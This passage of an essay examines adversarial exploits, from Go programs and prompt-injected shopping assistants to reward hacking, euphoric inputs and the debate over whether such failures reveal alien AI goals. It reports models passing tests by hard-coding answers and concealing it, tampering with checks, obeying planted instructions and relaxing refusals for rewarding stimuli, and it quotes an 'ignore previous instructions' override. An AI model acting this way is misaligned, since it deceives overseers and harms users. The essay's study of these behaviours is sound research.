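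Adding more examples has limits because fights in Go vary in the size of the groups, the number of empty points around them, and the number of other groups involved. Wu says that a person often understands the idea after a few examples, whereas a network needs examples of most combinations, and some combination will still be missing.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes. A program that only plays an opponent with its own blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, but didn't test this.

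The pass exploit is an exception because Wang and colleagues could state exactly when passing is safe, so a fixed rule stopped it completely. No one has written a similar rule for rings. Giving a network information about a rule isn't always enough either, since the gift attack worked even though KataGo's network receives the list of moves that the repetition rule forbids.

### KataGo since 2024

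Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples, but that the underlying research problem is unsolved. The project announced stronger networks on its website in March and April 2026 and released transformer networks that summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

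Better play in ordinary fights is weak evidence that a program can withstand deliberate attacks, since the 2022 version was already superhuman when it lost 97% of its games to an adversary. Attacks also beat the 2024 transformer, so the new design is no particular reason to expect safety. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against the 2026 networks, so their robustness is unknown.

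### How far does the case carry over?

An AI system should be easy to defend in Go. A player has at most 361 points to choose from on each turn, whereas a seller can write anything on a product page. Every successful exploit ends in a lost game, so a defender can measure the system's failures exactly, which is impossible when an assistant recommends a slightly worse pair of headphones. A perfect Go program would be both strong and impossible to exploit, while a filter for an assistant usually blocks some honest users.

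The attackers could also query a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked, which few outsiders can do with a hosted assistant. By a rough count, the fresh adversary from the arms race learned from about 140 million of its own moves and queried KataGo's network some 300 times for each, or around 40 billion times in total. At a million queries a day, that would take more than a century. A company that logs requests, limits their rate and closes suspicious accounts would stop a search like this long before it succeeded.

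These limits protect less than you would expect from the figure, because many exploits take far fewer queries. Nimase and colleagues' search of product descriptions needed an average of 74 responses per product. An attacker can also practise on a different system. The ninth-round adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it had never played, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Human players have used the ring attack against FineArt, a program whose files are not public. If a person can learn an exploit from a few game records, they need no queries to use it.

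Language models might be better than KataGo at generalising from examples of an attack, because they have also read explanations. Peng and colleagues' filters blocked most variants of a jailbreak after one example, though nobody searched for variants that got past them. Instructions alone have worked less well, since telling AI shoppers to ignore a product's position made little difference. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that most of the published language-model defences they tested failed once attackers adapted to them.

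Training against an opponent that adapts seems to help. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), researchers trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other. They then tested the defending model with four kinds of attack, including some that adapt to the model they are attacking. For one of the two models they defended, attack success rates fell from 45–62% to 7–25%.

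Tseng and colleagues also propose a defence in which the program keeps updating while the adversary learns to beat it. Developers of hosted assistants can already do this. The Go experiments tested this defence only weakly. The adversary for the December 2023 version trained for months against KataGo, switching to newer releases as they came out, and still learned to win. But those releases were not learning from its attacks, as a defender's updates would be.

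## What do these exploits show about an AI's goals?

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Such an AI would look truly helpful in ordinary conversations, so they look at unusual ones. Part of their evidence is that skilled users often find jailbreaks within hours of a new model's release. If they are right, today's exploits preview what such systems would do with more power. Whether the exploits support that conclusion depends on why they work.

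### Three ways for an exploit to work

KataGo rated its chances of winning as high while an adversary was surrounding its ring of stones. Nothing in those games suggests that KataGo had any goal other than winning. It misjudged the positions, and the patches helped by improving its judgement. A shopping assistant that mistakes a skilfully written comparison note for evidence may fail in the same way.

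Other exploits make an AI obey the wrong party. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a meal, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the money in the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but language models often do something similar. In *Magentic Marketplace*, planted instructions redirected payments in this way. An assistant that always tried to do what its user wanted would still fail if it couldn't tell the user's words from a seller's.

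An AI can also prefer the proxy to the target even when it can tell them apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected answers instead of writing a program that worked. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a user who said that it apologized when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. If it had only misunderstood the task, the correction should have helped. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes such behaviour to training with simplified scores. Its other examples include AI agents that tamper with the tests meant to check them.

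Only this preference for the proxy is comparable to a person seeking out junk food. Someone who drives to a shop for crisps usually knows what crisps are and isn't following orders. But a deployed AI rarely chooses its inputs. For example, sellers present their listings to a shopping assistant, which doesn't look for the most manipulative one. An outsider's exploit can therefore reveal a gap between proxy and target even if the AI has no tendency to seek out that gap.

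In principle, experiments can distinguish the three failures. Better information should correct a misjudgement, reliable labels on each speaker's words should correct misplaced obedience, and neither should change a preference. When Wen and colleagues made AI shoppers list the evidence for and against each claim, the models recommended flawed products less often, so misjudgement was probably part of the problem. But the results can be misleading. Telling AI shoppers to ignore a product's position made little difference, which could look like a preference for the top row. A misjudgement can also persist after correction, just as people still see an optical illusion after it has been explained.

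Jailbreaks are the hardest to classify. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, an optimistic essay, describes them as confusing a model about how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, without turning it evil, and predicts that they will become rarer as models improve. On that account, a jailbroken model has misjudged the trade-off, and its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would pursue if nobody were trying to confuse it.

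### When the AI does the searching

The pessimists' best argument applies even when no outsider is searching for exploits. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis points out that a learned judgement can be right on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search. An AI that plans carries out such a search when it thinks up many possible actions, scores each by its own sense of what is good, and takes the one with the highest score. If that sense has gaps, strong enough planning may find them.

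Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument with birth control. Human desires reliably led to children until people became clever enough to satisfy those desires without having children. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* suggests that a smarter Claude might invent something that is to harmlessness what birth control is to reproduction. Some Claude models resist attempts to make them harmful, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence of real harmlessness, because a model that cared about a brittle proxy for harmlessness would resist too.

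Applying the listing example to an AI's search over its own plans gives a surprisingly mild result. Suppose an AI writes a million plans whose real quality and scoring error are independent and follow the same bell curve. Measured in standard deviations of real quality, the best-scoring plan will have a score of about 6.9 and a real quality of about 3.4, which is better than 99.9% of the plans. A seller's rewrites all describe the same product, but an AI's plans differ in quality, so its search finds good plans as well as errors that raise the score. The pessimists are right only if the errors grow faster than the real differences in quality as the search reaches more unusual plans.

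Some learned graders do have errors like that. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for text that would get a high score from a grader ranked first on a public benchmark. Answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5 points. In two versions of the search, the researchers found gibberish that averaged 33.6 and 43.8 and beat the GPT-5 answer to the same question 97.6% and 100% of the time. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never won, so the high scores came from the search and not just from the text being off-distribution. However, the researchers turned off the penalty that developers often use to keep a model close to its starting point during training, so the experiment shows what a search can find but not what normal training does.

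Models trained on rewards also search for exploits themselves. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that learn to follow the letter of a system's rules while defeating its purpose, which it calls "societal hacking". Safety training rarely stopped them, because a request to maximize a reward looks harmless. Patches written by language models often fixed only the shallow exploits.

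### Would an AI look for its own weak points?

Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that users do the adversarial searching, and that ChatGPT doesn't steer normal conversations toward inputs that would make it break its rules. He considers perfect robustness the wrong standard, because torture, starvation or exhaustion could make any human act badly. He thinks the better test is whether a person or an AI moves toward or away from inputs that would corrupt its values. Most people try to avoid being tortured into immorality, and an AI that knew its weaknesses could likewise try to protect itself.

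Pope also denies that a system usually comes to want whatever its training rewarded. Yudkowsky had guessed that an AI trained hard to predict people might come to like tiny, human-like things that are easier to predict. Pope replies that human brains are also under strong pressure to predict what they will see next, yet few people sit in a dark room to make prediction easier. He also says that models told they could influence their own future training text didn't simply pick the most predictable text. In a later edit, Pope conceded that the comparison with human vision claims a little too much, since people may learn to dislike unpredictable surroundings.

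Pope argues that the ice cream comparison leaves out a step. Evolution built reward circuits that respond to sugar and fat, and each person then learns to like ice cream because eating it triggers those circuits. That makes modern humans a new training run in a new environment, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depends on one trained system meeting new inputs. The lesson for developers would be not to reward an AI for bad actions. Pope admits that this is hard, since the people who train a learned grader don't know exactly what it rewards.

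This reply places the danger in training rather than use. A deployed model that learns nothing from its conversations can't develop a preference for them. But developers do feed users' reactions back into training, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings before the flattering GPT-4o update. In Pope's analogy, this is when the AI eats the ice cream. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that a grader can be a poor guide to what training should reinforce.

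Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, see no reason in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) to expect that superintelligent AIs will face adversarially selected inputs. The evidence from shops and peer review counts against this, and people would have more to gain from manipulating the decisions of a more powerful AI. But this supports a worry about manipulation by people, which could happen even if the AI had decent goals.

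In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk and was about to join Anthropic at the time, takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that if an AI pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, slightly wrong values could produce a nearly worthless world. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse dangerous actions. Such refusals only have to work on the inputs that actually occur, so they can tolerate more error. Similarly, image classifiers still have adversarial examples but are reliable enough for many uses.

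The weak point is an AI with some long-term aims and some scruples. If a scruple blocks its best plan, it will tend to find the nearest plan the scruple doesn't cover, so in effect it searches for gaps in its own rules. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and says it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power if they have strange drives.

### Are adversarial examples signs of alien values?

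In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, Yudkowsky blamed adversarial examples on "weird squiggles" in what neural networks learn, and predicted that more computing power wouldn't remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system probably needs more capacity and data to get every small variation of an image right than to get most of them right. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both.

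In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reported an experiment that makes the squiggles look less arbitrary. They made tiny changes to pictures so that a classifier mislabelled them, taking a bird for a bicycle, for example. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. A person would see those labels as mistakes, but the new classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell birds from bicycles. This would also explain why an image that fools one classifier often fools others, which would be odd if each had its own random bugs.

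The experiment suggests that the classifier learned real patterns, but that its training data didn't specify which of several useful patterns mattered. Critics can take this as good news, since the classifiers learned something true about the world. But a pattern that predicts the label "bird" and isn't what people mean by the word is a learned proxy. The result therefore weakens the claim that neural networks are chaotic inside more than it weakens the claim that they can learn something other than what their developers meant. Not all errors are of this type, since those in the spheres experiment came from geometry.

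Better training can bring a classifier's patterns closer to ours. Davis describes how Aleksander Madry and colleagues used adversarial training to harden a classifier of handwritten digits. To fool it, a search had to make changes that a person would recognize, such as deleting part of a 9's loop to make it look like a 7 or a 4. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on hardened classifiers also sway people. Together, these results led Davis to think that the squiggles may be fixable after all.

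Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied in the comments that adversarial training treats symptoms. It also requires a list of changes the attacker may make and a correct answer for each altered input. With digits, developers can assume that a slightly altered 9 is still a 9. If the attacker is a powerful AI's own planning, it may change anything, and people would have to judge situations nobody has seen. People may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, so their answers could be wrong.

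Carlsmith also points to the head start that language models get from learning concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers shape their motives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that knowing a concept doesn't guarantee acting on it. Chatbots will explain that feeding a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, yet some have fed such delusions anyway. A drive to please may explain this, but Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a model may also lose track of what it knows six hours into a conversation.

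Barnett and colleagues think such failures are human rather than alien. Flattery, cheating, blackmail and antisemitism all have many human precedents. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but as a commenter on the essay pointed out, a human-like AI that blackmails people is still dangerous. The distinction matters more for predicting failures, because developers can anticipate human failings much more easily than strange ones.

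### What models choose when they can

The studies that come closest to the junk-food comparison search for inputs that an AI itself will prefer. The largest is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how they measured preferences in 56 models. They placed two conversations in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier. From many such answers they estimated an average value μ and a spread σ for each conversation. If values follow bell curves, the model picks A over B with probability

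P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If A is worth 1 more than B and both spreads are 1, the model picks A about 76% of the time.

Ren and colleagues then searched for inputs, which they call *euphorics*, that would win these comparisons. The best text for one model describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The best images look like noise to people, though models described them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a laughing baby. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20*, models preferred euphorics about a cozy afternoon to curing cancer. In contrived settings, they chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

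*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports another experiment, in which models chose repeatedly between several options, one of which delivered a euphoric. They came to pick that option most of the time. Models were also more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them more of the euphoric. This is real evidence for the pessimists, because an outside search produced the stimulus, as a food company's search might produce a snack, and the models then sought it out and relaxed their rules to get more.

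The same study also supports Pope. Models rated jailbreak attempts the worst of all the common types of conversation, at −1.63 on a scale where 0 separates good from bad, below even conversations with users in crisis (−1.34). When models could end bad conversations, they often tried to. A model that dislikes jailbreak attempts and leaves them is avoiding inputs that would break its values.

Neither result is easy to interpret. A model that sees kittens in a picture of noise may have an ordinary liking for kittens and have misjudged the picture. The cancer result may partly reflect the search itself. The researchers kept whichever of two texts won a forced choice, so the answers may exaggerate the preference just as a rewritten listing exaggerates a product. However, the euphorics also raised models' self-reported mood and made their writing more cheerful, although the search had not selected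 for either. Across 42 models, the direct happiness ratings agreed only moderately with the choices between pairs, with an average correlation of 0.47, though it was higher for more capable models.

Williams objects that such tests don't separate feeling good from preferring something, judging it valuable or playing a character who likes it. Whether the model feels anything matters less here than whether it will act to get the input. Role-play matters a lot, because a model that plays a cheerful assistant may drop the preference when it plays someone else, whereas people can't drop a craving for sugar that easily. In a podcast episode that Qureshi summarizes, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans guesses that most of a model's sophisticated behaviour comes from such characters and not from a hidden alien agent, though he adds that reward hacking may be a sign of a separate drive for reward.

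Some evidence suggests that AI flattery draws on human concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, whose work Williams reviews, found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotions. When they strengthened the pattern for "loving", the model flattered more. Strengthening "desperate" led to more blackmail and more cheating on tasks. They found no patterns specific to the assistant's own emotions; the model used the same ones for users and for characters in stories.

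Two other studies give models more freedom over their inputs. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), AI agents moved around a virtual building with letters to read in its rooms. Claude Opus 4 often stopped in the hallways to write diary entries instead of reading. Rewards also disrupted the preferences that agents had stated. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) lets models rewrite themselves. In its "happiness mode", researchers ask a model to create a happier version of itself, and in its "freedom mode" they set no goal. Freedom mode is the better test of whether an AI looks for superstimuli on its own, because in happiness mode it is told to do so.

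### Which observations would count?

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits any evidence. If an AI behaves well, it may be hiding strange motives, just as a coworker who brings cookies may be planning to poison the office. Carlsmith adds that people who learn from an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations should learn from its good behaviour too. The dispute over exploits is easier to test than the one over superintelligence, because the two sides should expect different results from experiments that researchers could run now:

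| Experiment | Result that favours the pessimists | Result that favours the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a shopping assistant that one site is full of manipulative listings and let it choose where to look | It goes there anyway, even though its customers do worse | It avoids the site or discounts what it reads there |
| Have an AI pick the best of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 of its own plans, and ask independent experts to rate the winners | Beyond some point, more search makes the plans worse | The plans improve or level off |
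| Search for euphorics against each new generation of models | They keep beating outcomes that people care about far more | They lose their pull, or become things people would also choose |
| Harden a model against known exploits and search again | The new exploits still look meaningless to people | The new exploits would fool people too |

A good result in the first experiment would be weaker evidence than a bad one, since a model may choose the honest site because it recognizes a test. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about friendly behaviour in general, because training rewards a model for appearing friendly. Researchers could reduce the problem by hiding the choice inside a long, ordinary task and making the manipulative site quicker to use, so that the model has a reason to use it. The problem affects the second experiment less, because that experiment measures the quality of the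 plans regardless of the model's motives.
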